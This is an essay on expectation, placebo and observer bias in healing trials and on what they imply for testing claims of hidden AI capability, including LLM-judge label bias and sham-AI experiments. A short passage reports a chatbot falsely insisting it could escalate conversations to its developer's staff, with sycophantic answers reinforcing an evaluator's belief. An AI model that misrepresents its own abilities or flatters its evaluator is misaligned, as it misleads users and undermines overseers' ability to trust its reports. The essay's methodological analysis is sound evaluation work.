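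Before anyone knew their group, patients also rated how much they expected distant healing to help. Those who expected more had better physical health at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their initial physical health (p = 0.003). This is the trial's most direct evidence about expectation, but the trial did not assign expectations at random. Patients who expected more may have differed in other ways that could help them recover regardless of what the healers did.

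At the end of the trial, the researchers asked the blinded patients whether they thought they had received healing. About 19% of those who had received it said yes, as did 18% of those who hadn't, so the patients clearly couldn't tell. But those who said yes had improved much more. Among patients who received no healing, those who believed they had received it improved by 0.95 standard deviations, while the others improved by 0.2.

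Belief may have made people well, but getting well may also have produced the belief, since a patient who feels much better after six months has a good reason to conclude that a healer was at work. The researchers asked only afterward, and Walach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which came first. *Practice, practitioner, or placebo?* reports a similar problem in an acupuncture trial with 221 patients, where patients' belief in the treatment and their confidence in the outcome reinforced each other.

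Of the 189 blinded patients who answered, 154 thought they had not received healing. Yet the blinded patients as a group improved about as much as the patients who knew they were receiving it. If hope explains this, a slim chance of receiving healing must have helped patients about as much as being certain of it.

### Patients who knew that strangers were praying

A much larger American trial tested whether patients' knowledge that others were praying for them affected an outcome they didn't report themselves. Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, enrolled 1,802 people about to have heart bypass surgery. Three Christian groups prayed for some of them for 14 days, starting the night before the operation. Nurses who didn't know the assignments then searched the medical records for complications.

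| What the patient knew | Prayers from the groups | Patients with a complication |
|---|---|---|
| May or may not be prayed for | Yes | 52% (315 of 604) |
| May or may not be prayed for | No | 51% (304 of 597) |
| Will be prayed for | Yes | 59% (352 of 601) |

The patients in the first two rows differed only in whether the groups prayed for them, and prayer made no difference. Comparing the first and third rows shows the effect of certainty: patients who knew they were being prayed for did worse than those who were unsure. Benson and colleagues had expected the opposite and planned the trial around a drop from 40% to 30%. No fourth group of patients knew that they would not be prayed for, so the trial can't show whether such patients would have done even worse.

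Since the nurses were blinded, politeness and disappointment can't explain the result. Either the news affected patients' bodies, perhaps by alarming them, or the result was a fluke. Irregular heartbeat accounted for much of the excess, and stress might conceivably cause it, but Benson and colleagues had no clear explanation and said the result "may be a chance finding".

Chance looks like the more likely explanation. The p-value was 0.025, at the threshold the researchers had set for each of their two main comparisons. In a summary for family doctors, Shaughnessy estimated one extra complication for every 14 patients, but with an interval from 7 to 96. Major complications were less common among the certain patients, at 14%, than among the uncertain patients who also received prayer, at 18%.

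At the trial's halfway check, the complication rates in the prayer groups were 63% for the certain patients and 51% for the uncertain ones. Subtracting those patients from the final totals leaves 166 complications among 304 certain patients (55%) and 164 among 305 uncertain ones (54%), so the effect had almost disappeared in the second half of the trial.

The difference in expectation may also have been tiny. About 96% of all patients already believed that friends, relatives or their congregation would be praying for them, so most learned from the envelope only whether some strangers would pray for them too.

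### A large effect in a small trial

*Towards a Model of Distant Healing* (Easter, 2011), a doctoral study in Edinburgh, repeated the four-group design on a small scale. Easter assigned 60 people with arthritis to six weeks of distant healing or none, and told about half of them which they were getting. Six healers took part, each using their own technique.

Among patients who knew their group, those receiving healing improved by 5.0 points on a general health questionnaire, and those receiving none got worse by 1.8. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations, larger than the average in the acupuncture trials. Among patients who didn't know their group, those receiving healing did slightly worse than those receiving none. At first sight, this is what we would expect if distant healing works only through the patient's knowledge of it.

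But of the two informed groups, the one that would get healing started out sicker, at 27.5 against 22.8 on a scale where higher scores mean worse health. That group had more room to improve, and regression to the mean would also have favored it. Once Easter adjusted for the starting scores, the interaction was no longer close to significant (p = 0.173). The title of the journal version, *It's good to know* (2011), suggests a stronger finding than the adjusted result supports.

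The blinded patients give a rough idea of how much luck was involved. Among them, those who received healing did 0.32 standard deviations worse than those who didn't, and few people would conclude from this that secret healing is harmful. If chance can produce a difference of 0.32 in one half of the trial, it could have produced a good part of the 0.76 in the other half.

Belief in distant healing predicted nothing in Edinburgh, whereas expecting to benefit predicted physical health in EUHEALS. The two questions are different, since someone can think distant healing is possible but doubt that it will do much for their own hands. Or the Edinburgh trial, which was smaller, may have had too few patients to detect an effect. Easter knew from the start that 60 patients would probably not be enough, and planned a larger trial, but couldn't get ethics approval or the money.

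Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size, which is a problem for this whole kind of research. Each row of a four-group trial contains only half the patients, and the interaction is the difference between the effects measured in the two rows, so it includes the random error from both. EUHEALS had 409 patients, and its results were still inconclusive.

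An AI test can avoid much of this. A patient can be in only one group and needs six months to produce a result, while a tester can run the same model under every condition, thousands of times, in fresh conversations. But the evaluator carries the same expectations from one conversation to the next.

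## How expectation in evaluators differs from expectation in patients

Expecting relief can reduce a patient's pain, so her expectation can contribute to the outcome. An evaluator's expectation can't improve a language model in the same way. Someone who believes that a chatbot can break codes may write helpful prompts, try again after every failure and mark the answers generously. The chatbot may then score higher without getting any better at breaking codes.

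Two simple formulas show the difference, with *e* standing for what someone expects.

- Patient's reported pain = pain felt (*e*) + reporting error (*e*)
- Model's score = quality of its answers to an input (*e*) + grading error (*e*)

An evaluator's expectation can change the prompts, hints and number of attempts the model gets, and how its answers are graded. It doesn't change how the model turns a given input into an answer, because the developer fixed that in training. Training the model further or letting it store memories of earlier conversations does change this, which is a good reason to test a fixed version.

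The effect of an evaluator's expectations is easier to undo than the effect of a patient's, because a researcher can run a different prompt on the same model or have another grader score its saved answers.

### Healing seeds, cells and animals

Some healing researchers have tried to avoid the effects of patients' hopes by treating seeds, cells and animals. Roe, Sonnex and Roxburgh (2015), in *Two meta-analyses of noncontact healing studies*, combined 49 such studies. They reasoned that plants are unlikely to expect anything from a healing study or to have relatives who pray for them. Animals are less certain, since a mouse may respond to gentle handling.

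On average, the targets that received healing did better than the controls. The correlation between receiving healing and doing well was 0.258, so healing would explain about 7% of the variation (the square of the correlation). In the 22 studies with adequate methods, the correlation was 0.115, so healing would explain a little over 1%.

Seeds can't expect to be healed, so if healing doesn't work, these results probably come from the people who ran the studies, or from researchers publishing their successes and not their failures. Roe and colleagues found signs of both. Three judges rated each study's methods from a copy without the researchers' names or the results. Studies with better randomization tended to find smaller effects (a correlation of −0.41, p = 0.004), as did studies that blinded their investigators better, though that correlation was weaker (−0.28, p = 0.055). Studies with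 null or negative results also seemed to be missing from the literature.

A hopeful researcher who knows which tray the healer will treat can produce an effect by giving that tray the healthier seeds, watering it more carefully or counting a doubtful sprout as a success. An evaluator who believes in a model can do much the same by choosing questions that suit it, writing better prompts for it and counting doubtful answers as correct.

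Roe and colleagues consider the remaining effect promising enough to justify better trials. They calculated that it would take more than 46,000 unpublished null studies to cancel the overall result. But that figure is correct only if the missing studies average zero, and some of them probably had negative results. The judges also gave the studies an average of only 4.3 out of 10 for quality, so even the better ones may have serious flaws. Poor methods don't fully explain the results, though, because the plant studies had below-average quality ratings but the smallest effects, at 0.125, compared with 0.342 for cells and tissue samples.

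The same review combined 57 studies of human patients and got a correlation of 0.203, slightly lower than for the other targets. Blinding should have canceled much of the effect of patients' hopes, so this comparison doesn't show that those hopes have no effect. But if healing doesn't work, the comparison suggests that researchers and journals can produce an apparent healing effect of the usual size even when patients' expectations contribute nothing.

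### Assessors who know who was treated

The best evidence about evaluators comes from trials in which two assessors judge the same patients and only one knows who got the treatment. Any consistent difference between their scores is observer bias, the effect of an assessor's expectations on the recorded outcome.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues have collected such trials in several reviews. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) covers outcomes with two possible values, such as healed or not healed. The measure of benefit is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it. Assessors who knew patients' treatment assignments exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average, by misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients.

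A few errors by a hopeful assessor can make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose that a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 20 in each remain ill. The assessor wrongly records 6 of the ill patients in the treated group as recovered, leaving 14 recorded as ill, compared with 20 in the control group. The odds ratio falls from 1 to 0.65, although the assessor was right about 97% of all the patients. Similarly, two graders in an AI test can agree on nearly every answer while one grader's scores show a false effect, provided that all the disagreements shift the result in the same direction.

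The bias also appears with other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* puts it at 0.23 standard deviations for ratings on a scale (interval 0.06 to 0.40) and 27% for the time until an event. A newer and larger review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 66 trials with 9,451 patients, and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by about 29%.

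*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* says that assessors are less biased than patients. The estimates of 0.23 standard deviations for assessors and 0.56 for patients who knew their treatment fit that claim, but the 0.56 came mostly from acupuncture trials, and which bias is larger probably depends on the treatment. The clearer difference is that some of the patients' 0.56 may be real relief, whereas all of the assessors' 0.23 is error, because both assessors looked at the same patients.

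Moustgaard's 2020 MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, however, found no average bias from unblinded observers in 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes. The ratio between unblinded and blinded results was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18, whereas the newer review's 29% corresponds to a ratio of 0.71. Results also did not clearly depend on how subjective the outcome was, across a range from heart rate to a depression scale. Moustgaard and Hróbjartsson worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

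The most likely explanation is that MetaBLIND compared different trials with each other, which also weakened its results for patients. It also had to infer from published descriptions whether some assessors were blinded, and its main analysis counted unclear cases as unblinded. Misclassifying assessors would pull the ratio toward 1. When two assessors judge the same patients, the only difference is what the assessors know. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, therefore rates certainty as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them.

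The within-trial figures may still be too high for an ordinary trial, because researchers probably use two sets of assessors when they already suspect a problem. For testing AI, though, the within-trial method is the obvious one to copy, because it is easy to give the same answers to two graders.

### Describing a model as better or worse than it is

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI experiment much like EUHEALS, the four-group distant-healing trial. The experiment varied how good a model was separately from how good its users thought it was.

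The experiment had 162 participants in the US and six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each family had a bottom, middle and top tier, running from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, each participant saw a web page describing their model, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Morabito and colleagues paired every model with every description in its family, and assigned nine people to each pairing. A third of participants therefore had a model worse than its description ("oversold"), a third had one that was better ("undersold") and a third had an accurate description.

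Participants worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases for sets of letters, such as "Your Orientation Lacks Direction" for YOLD. The best entry for each task won $10.

The description affected what people thought of the model. Before using it, participants given an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those given a modest one. After three tasks, both groups' ratings were more accurate, but the gap had not fully closed. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's true tier (p = 0.003), but whether the description was inflated, accurate or modest made no detectable difference (p = 0.51).

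Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed during the session, with a standardized coefficient of about 0.5, but the quality of their work did not. Some of that link is unsurprising, since each person gave both answers within about an hour, but it is still a reason to doubt user ratings as a measure of capability.

Morabito and colleagues also think the description changed users' input. On the acronym task, oversold users sent more and shorter messages, while undersold users wrote longer ones and built more on the model's suggestions. But the groups also had different models. A bottom-tier model can't be undersold and a top-tier model can't be oversold, so 36 of the 54 oversold participants had a bottom-tier model, and 36 of the 54 undersold participants had a top-tier one. Oversold users may have sent many short messages because a weak model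 kept giving poor answers.

The finding about quality has a weakness too. A language model, GPT-5, scored all the work. Its prompts contained nothing about the descriptions, so they couldn't bias its scoring toward either group. But its scores were noisy. They correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as poorly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. For work that people had produced with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. GPT-5 also scored some work that people had produced with GPT-5 itself.

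Noise like this doesn't create differences between groups, but it can hide them. In the published figures, the estimated effect of overselling on quality is 0.14 standard deviations per step, from undersold to accurate to oversold, with an implied interval of about −0.11 to 0.39. Moving up one true tier added 0.44. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the true tier matters, but it can't rule out that a flattering description helps people get somewhat better work from the same model.

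### People who thought an AI was helping them

In sham-AI experiments, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. The participants are more like patients than evaluators, because they perform the task themselves, and believing they have help might make them try harder or relax. Three such experiments gave different results.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people online word puzzles. In the first experiment, some participants believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty according to their mistakes. They expected to do better than people without an AI, and afterward they thought they had. Others believed that an AI was reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam, which had no significant effect on their expectations. Neither belief changed how many puzzles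 people solved. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the imaginary webcam AI. This time, believing in the AI raised their ratings of their own performance, but again not their accuracy.

By contrast, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, found an improvement. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. When they read on the screen that the AI was active, they responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. For comparison, practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

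von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used a computer mouse. They told 28 students that it was ordinary, that it had predictive AI or that it had AI guided by a biosensor, and each student tried all three. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a small setup error and had students rest a hand on a sensor that measured nothing. Expected performance rose from 3.6 out of 7 for the ordinary mouse to about 5.6 for both AI versions. Speed, accuracy, workload and usability showed no reliable difference, and no student suspected a trick.

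The results on performance conflict less than they seem to. Kloft's participants were about 1.1% faster with the sham AI. The students' combined measure of speed and accuracy was also about 1.1% higher with the biosensor mouse than with the ordinary one (5.60 bits per second against 5.54). Von Felten and colleagues had planned their experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so they had little chance of telling a difference that small from luck.

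Kloft and colleagues may also have been too confident in their result. They analyzed about 22,500 separate key presses with a statistical model that let people differ in their average speed, but not in how much the sham AI affected them. That tends to make an average effect look more certain than it is. The effect was also about the same among people who said afterward that they hadn't believed in the AI. If belief made people faster, the effect should have been weaker in this group.

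The conflicting results on how people rated their experience have more to do with the tasks and questions. Kosch's participants judged how well they had done at an unfamiliar puzzle game. Von Felten's students filled in standard questionnaires about a device they had used for years, which may have made them less likely to imagine a difference. In interviews, though, several called the predictive mouse "smoother" or "faster".

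Together, the three show that a claim about AI easily raises people's expectations, sometimes changes how they rate their own work, and changes the work itself very little or not at all. An evaluator who relies on feeling helped could therefore be badly wrong.

Experienced professionals can be wrong in the same way. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 of their own programming tasks. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

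That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. In METR's early 2026 follow-up, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval still included no change. METR also warned that many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The original developers' mistake is still instructive, because they knew their own projects well and had just done the work, yet got the direction of the effect wrong.

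### When a language model does the grading

An LLM judge can react to what it reads about the thing it is grading, even though it has no career or reputation to protect. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a short blog post on each of ten topics. All three then judged all 30 posts, which were shown with no author's name, the correct name or one of two sets of false names.

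The names on the posts strongly affected which ones the models chose as best. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% with the correct names, and 51% when its posts carried Claude's name. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under the correct name and 18% under Gemini's. Separate ratings for coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points.

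Saraf and colleagues conclude that Claude's name raises scores and Gemini's lowers them. Their design can't fully separate the two effects, because every set of false labels changed all three names at once. When Gemini's posts carried Claude's name, for instance, GPT-4o's posts carried Gemini's. With only ten topics, a change in which post is preferred on one topic can move a result by 10 points. The models tested are also old now, and current ones may react to other names or to none.

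If a grading prompt describes one set of answers as coming from an "awakened" or "enhanced" model, that description could change an LLM judge's scores even if the answers stay the same. This matters for a test of hidden capability whichever name the judge prefers, and whether or not it expects anything in the sense that a person does. The usual remedy for human graders, hiding which model wrote each answer, also works for an LLM judge and is easier to apply. A person may remember or guess the source, whereas researchers can delete the description and start the judge in a new conversation. Deleting a name doesn't help if the judge can recognize the model from its style, though.

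### A chatbot that persuades its evaluator

A chatbot, unlike a seed, can persuade the researcher who is testing it. Its replies are the evidence in the test, but they may also shape what the evaluator expects. Evidence and the source of expectations are usually easier to separate in healing trials, where a researcher can measure a patient's blood pressure without listening to the healer, however persuasive the healer may be.

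Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), measured how well chatbots change minds. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

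Those conversations were about politics, and people may be harder to persuade about a chatbot's abilities, which they can sometimes check for themselves. But users who ask a chatbot about its supposed abilities get just that kind of dense, confident explanation. Steven Adler knew that ChatGPT couldn't escalate a conversation to OpenAI's staff, but when it insisted that it could, he wondered whether it was true.

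A chatbot's claim to an ability can also lead the evaluator to expect it and ask more leading questions. Sycophancy then produces more confident answers, which persuade the evaluator further. Warning the evaluator about this is unlikely to be enough. It is safer for someone who hasn't read the conversation to grade the answers, seeing only the output that the claim is about. If the claim is that a chatbot can decrypt messages, the grader needs the decrypted message, not the chatbot's account of how it decrypted it.

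### Skepticism is an expectation too

Someone who expects a model to fail can bias a test as much as someone who expects it to succeed. Clinical assessors, for example, don't always favor the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2014) separates out some unusual trials that compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for a viral eye infection. Unblinded assessors in these trials tended to favor the intravenous form, which was the control, perhaps because they expected a drip to work better than a pill.

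Low expectations may also lower an AI's ratings. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a large language model and a smaller, more energy-efficient one. People who chose the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied with it and thought its quality was lower, though both groups wrote similar prompts. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. But because people chose their own model, those who picked the efficient one may have differed in other ways.

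Deliberately making people skeptical of AI is hard. Kloft and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users slower and more stressed. Those participants still expected it to help. In an online follow-up, some participants had to answer questions correctly to show that they understood the warning. They no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall. A disclaimer at the start of an evaluation may therefore do little to counter earlier hype.

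A skeptical evaluator can bias the grading, for instance by marking a correct answer wrong because its format is unusual. Another grader can fix that later. A more serious problem is weak elicitation, which means too little effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. If a skeptic tries one vague prompt, gets a poor answer and stops, fair grading can't recover the good answer the model might have given to a better prompt.

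Evaluators who try too hard cause the opposite problem by giving the model hints. When testing a claim of hidden capability, it therefore makes sense to have a believer write the prompts before seeing the questions, and to have someone else grade the answers without knowing which ones the believer hopes for. If the model still fails, it is hard to blame the failure on a lack of enthusiasm.

The table below sets the different people, and the LLM judge, side by side.

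| Whose belief | What it can change | What removes or reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | Her symptoms, her behavior and what she reports | A convincing sham, which makes expectations about equal in both groups |
| A clinical assessor | The recorded outcome, but not the patient's condition | Hiding who got the treatment |
| A researcher healing seeds or cells | Which targets get healing, how they are handled and what counts as success | Random assignment, and blinding everyone who handles or counts them |
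| A person prompting a model | The wording, hints and number of attempts, and so the answers | Prompts and attempts fixed in advance, with equal effort for every version |
| A person using an AI for their own work | Their opinion of the AI, and perhaps their own effort | Measuring the time taken or the quality of the work |
| A human grader or an LLM judge | The score, but not the answers | Hiding names and descriptions, and grading the same answers again |
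| Anyone the chatbot has persuaded | The prompts, the grading and the decision to stop | A grader who sees the answers but not the conversation |

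## Building a sham for the claimed ability

A sham healer must look like a real one, hold sessions of the same length, and be just as attentive and confident, but must not supply the energy or the intention to heal. The claimant has to name the ingredient the sham should lack, because a tester who guesses may leave out the wrong one.

An early trial of Therapeutic Touch had a poorly matched control. In 1979 Heidt gave some heart patients five minutes of Therapeutic Touch and others five minutes of "casual touch", in which a nurse took their pulse at the chest, wrist and feet. Anxiety fell more with Therapeutic Touch. But in a highly critical review, *Survey of "Research" on Therapeutic Touch*, Linda Rosa (1996) relays the objection that having one's pulse taken in four places can feel invasive. The nurse also made remarks that patients could have heard as bad news.

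Patients' confidence in a treatment is harder to match than the therapist's hand movements. *Craniosacral therapy for migraine*, a trial plan for a hands-on treatment, describes a control intended to seem equally promising to patients. They lie among small magnets, half of them inactive and the rest placed so that their fields don't reach the body. At each visit the therapist takes readings with a magnetic field meter, partly to make the therapy more believable and partly to have something to do.

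A sham can also leave out too much. In *Does Osteopathic Heart-Focused Palpation Modify Heart Rate Variability in Stressed Participants*, the sham therapists placed their hands on the chest and back for 15 to 20 minutes. They used no osteopathic technique, didn't talk to the patient, didn't attend to what they felt and had no intention of treating. If patients do better with the real treatment, the conversation could be the reason.

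### Nurses who count backward

Janet Quinn, a nursing researcher, devised the best-known sham for Therapeutic Touch. Volunteer nurses learned the hand movements and performed them while silently counting back from 100 by sevens, which kept their minds off healing. In Quinn's 1982 trial with 60 heart patients, anxiety fell significantly more with the real treatment than with the sham. Quinn could not repeat the result in a later study.

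In *Effects of therapeutic touch on tension headache pain*, Keller and Bzdek (1986) used Quinn's sham with 60 people who had headaches. Over the next four hours, pain fell by an average of 70% after Therapeutic Touch, twice the reduction after the sham. Linda Rosa reports that the difference was significant only when the researchers left out sham patients who had taken painkillers during that time. Neither analysis is fair, because including those patients attributes the painkillers' effect to the sham, and excluding them undoes the random assignment.

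The share of people who needed more relief is a better guide, and it favors Therapeutic Touch. Osterlund, a practitioner, reports in the sympathetic review *Healing Touch* that 17% needed more relief after the real treatment and 50% after the sham. But Keller and Bzdek gave the treatments themselves, so they knew which patients were getting the sham and may have treated them differently.

A trial by another nursing researcher, Meehan, did not support the headache result. Meehan gave each of 108 surgical patients Therapeutic Touch, a sham or an injection of a narcotic painkiller. Their average pain scores afterward were 53, 62 and 37, and the difference between Therapeutic Touch and the sham was not statistically significant. The narcotic group makes this result more informative because it shows that the trial could detect strong pain relief. An AI test can include a similar check by giving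 the model an aid known to help, such as a calculator for arithmetic.

Critics also asked whether a nurse doing subtraction can fairly be compared with one calmly meditating. The strain might show, and Meehan thought patients might guess they were getting the sham.

### Two practitioners are not enough

Gordon, Merenstein and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Therapeutic Touch on Patients with Osteoarthritis of the Knee*, took more care to make the sham look like the real treatment. They chose a sham practitioner who resembled the real one in sex, age and health-care experience. They also filmed both at work to make sure observers couldn't tell them apart. Patients who received the real treatment reported less pain and more activity than those who received the sham or only their usual care.

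The trial was small, with 27 patients, and the groups were not equal before treatment. On a measure of difficulty with everyday activities, where higher is worse, the real-treatment group started with an average of 0.33 and the sham group with 0.89.

The trial also had only one practitioner of each kind. If patients liked one woman better, her group could have done better even without any energy field, and matching the two women's age and sex wouldn't prevent that. The chemotherapy trial of Reiki had the same weakness. Using several real and several sham practitioners would make it less likely that the result depends on one person's charm. For the same reason, a test of an AI prompt should use several sham prompts, since any one of them might suit the model unusually well or badly.

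Another solution is to have the same person give both treatments. In *A Randomised Controlled Single-Blind Trial of the Efficacy of Reiki*, the experimenter sat about a metre behind participants who wore blindfolds and headphones, and either sent Reiki or didn't. Gordon and colleagues had rejected this approach for Therapeutic Touch because trained practitioners are said to heal automatically once they start the movements. The same language model can be used for both treatments without this problem, because a new conversation with memory switched off keeps nothing from an earlier "awakening".

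### Actors and an empty cabinet

*Spiritual healing as a therapy for chronic pain* (Abbot, Harkness and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of 120 patients whose pain had resisted conventional treatment. Some spent half an hour a week with a healer or with someone imitating one. The rest took part in a test of distant healing, which the review *Is energy healing an effective non-pharmacological therapy for improving symptom management* (Rao, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes. The healer sat in a cabinet and could see the patient through a one-way mirror. For the control group, the cabinet was empty, and the researchers moved a chair now and then to make it sound occupied.

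The table shows average scores on a pain questionnaire before and after eight weekly sessions. Higher scores mean more pain.

| Condition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer in the room | 32.8 | 23.3 | −9.5 |
| Imitation healer in the room | 33.1 | 26.1 | −7.0 |
| Healer in the cabinet | 29.6 | 24.0 | −5.6 |
| Empty cabinet | 31.0 | 21.0 | −10.0 |

Healing did not significantly outperform its sham in either part, and the patients who sat beside an empty cabinet improved the most. Abbot and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Patients in both healing groups also reported more "unusual experiences" during sessions than the controls did. If patients can sense a healer inside a cabinet, a test like Emily Rosa's would show it much more directly than a pain questionnaire.

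Researchers near Seattle used actors to separate the effect of Reiki from that of touch, which the chemotherapy trial couldn't do. They assigned 100 adults with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, to a Reiki master or an actor, who treated them with or without touch. After 16 sessions over eight weeks, neither Reiki nor touch had improved pain or any other outcome measured, and the four groups' results were still nearly identical three months later.

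*Evaluation of the Impacts of Reiki Touch Therapy on Patients* (Gökdere Çinar, Alpar and Ilhan) reported a significant difference between Reiki and sham Reiki in fibromyalgia. That trial had half as many patients and a quarter as many sessions as the Seattle trial, so the Seattle result deserves more weight.

### Checking that the sham is convincing

*A study to test the effectiveness of placebo Reiki standardization procedures* (Mansour, 1999) describes a trial run of a sham Reiki treatment. The researchers chose two Reiki practitioners and then found two people who closely resembled them. A Reiki master taught the look-alikes the technique but did not initiate them. Reiki teaches that only an initiated practitioner can give Reiki, so by its own standard the look-alikes could give only a sham treatment.

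Participants received two sessions, both real, both sham or one of each, and then answered questions about them. In the last of four rounds, none of the four breast cancer patients and four observers could tell the real practitioners from the look-alikes. This is encouraging, but eight people are too few to establish that the sham is convincing. Even if one person in four could tell the difference, there would be a 10% chance of picking eight people who couldn't.

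Researchers can also ask patients during the trial which treatment they think they received. Blankfield, Sulzmann and colleagues (2001), in *Therapeutic Touch in the Treatment of Carpal Tunnel Syndrome*, compared real and sham Therapeutic Touch in 21 people with a compressed nerve in the wrist. Half of those who had the sham and a quarter of those who had the real treatment thought they had received the real one, and everyone else was unsure.

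Some researchers mislead participants to make the sham more convincing. According to *Does Reiki Benefit Mental Health Symptoms Above Placebo?*, one team led the people in its placebo group to believe that the hands-on Reiki group was the placebo. A test with an AI model doesn't need this deception, although the people who prompt and grade the model may still need to be blinded.

### Could a sham healer heal by accident?

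Blankfield and colleagues found no difference between Therapeutic Touch and the sham on pain, relaxation or the speed of nerve signals. But both groups improved on all three right after a session. One possible reason is that relaxing warms the hands, and warm nerves carry signals faster. Another is that the sham nurses healed their patients by accident.

The sham nurses had no training in Therapeutic Touch and were supposed to count backward from 100 throughout each session. All four admitted afterward that their minds had wandered, and one had wished a patient well. This sham contained the active ingredient if a kind thought and hand movements are enough to heal.

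The objection is fair, but it also weakens the claim, because the training adds nothing if an untrained and distracted nurse heals as well as a trained one. A trial can also avoid the problem by having no healer in the control group, so that no sham healer can wish the patients well. Patients beside an empty cabinet did at least as well as those beside a cabinet with a healer inside. Blinded patients in the EUHEALS distant-healing trial did about equally well with or without a healer.

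Because Reiki requires an initiation, uninitiated sham practitioners should not be able to heal by accident. In *Effect of Reiki treatments on functional recovery in patients in poststroke rehabilitation* (2002), practitioners did not know whether they were giving real or sham Reiki and could not work it out. The sham practitioners felt heat in their hands more often than the real ones. Reiki had no effect on recovery or depression. The favorable review mentioned above suggests that the initiation may not have worked. That is possible, but if neither practitioners nor patients can tell when an initiation has worked, no trial could count against Reiki.

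A sham can also do harm. In 1984 a researcher named Fedoruk gave 17 premature babies real Therapeutic Touch, a mock version and no treatment, each on two occasions. The babies seemed less stressed with the real version, but the mock version had made them more stressed. Comparing only these two versions would make Therapeutic Touch look effective even if it did nothing. Only a comparison with the untreated sessions could show which version caused the difference, so a trial needs an untreated condition as well as a sham.

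### Why a waiting list can't replace a sham

Healing trials often compare treated patients with people who are waiting for treatment. Rao and colleagues describe one by Wiesendanger, Werthmüller and others, with 119 chronically ill people in Switzerland and Germany. Sixty received distant healing for five months, some with an amulet or phone contact with the healer, and 59 waited. The healing group's quality of life ended up 0.66 standard deviations better, a fairly large effect.

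But the patients knew whether they were waiting. The acupuncture trials and EUHEALS suggest that this knowledge alone could account for most of the benefit.

For a prompt that supposedly unlocks a hidden ability, the equivalent of a waiting-list control is the same model without the prompt. That comparison may be enough to refute the claim, but if the prompt raises the score, it can't show why. The improvement may come entirely from the prompt's length or an instruction to check answers, rather than from the part the user believes unlocks the ability.

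### A sham polyp detector

Doctors have already tested an AI system against a sham. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches video of the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can analyze the same video and flag likely polyps. Doctors in earlier trials found more polyps with such software, but they knew when it was on and might have searched harder because they were testing a promising new tool.

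In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,010 patients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, to a real detector or a sham system. The system's output appeared on a second monitor visible only to an observer, who reported the alerts to the doctor. Neither the doctor nor the patient knew which system was running.

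The setup gave both groups an extra person in the room and a second screen. A sham of this kind should also raise some false alerts, because doctors would soon recognize a silent one as fake. False alerts also let researchers measure how much interruptions alone help. Any interruption might make a doctor look again at a patch of bowel and find something, even if the software had picked the patch at random, so the real detector has to do better than random alerts.

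Doctors found at least one adenoma in more patients with the real detector (165 of 484, or 34%) than with the sham (132 of 478, or 28%), a difference of about one patient for every 15 examined. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.03 to 1.79, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The polyps that doctors missed and the detector caught were typically small, flat and similar in color to their surroundings, the kind for which help would be most useful.

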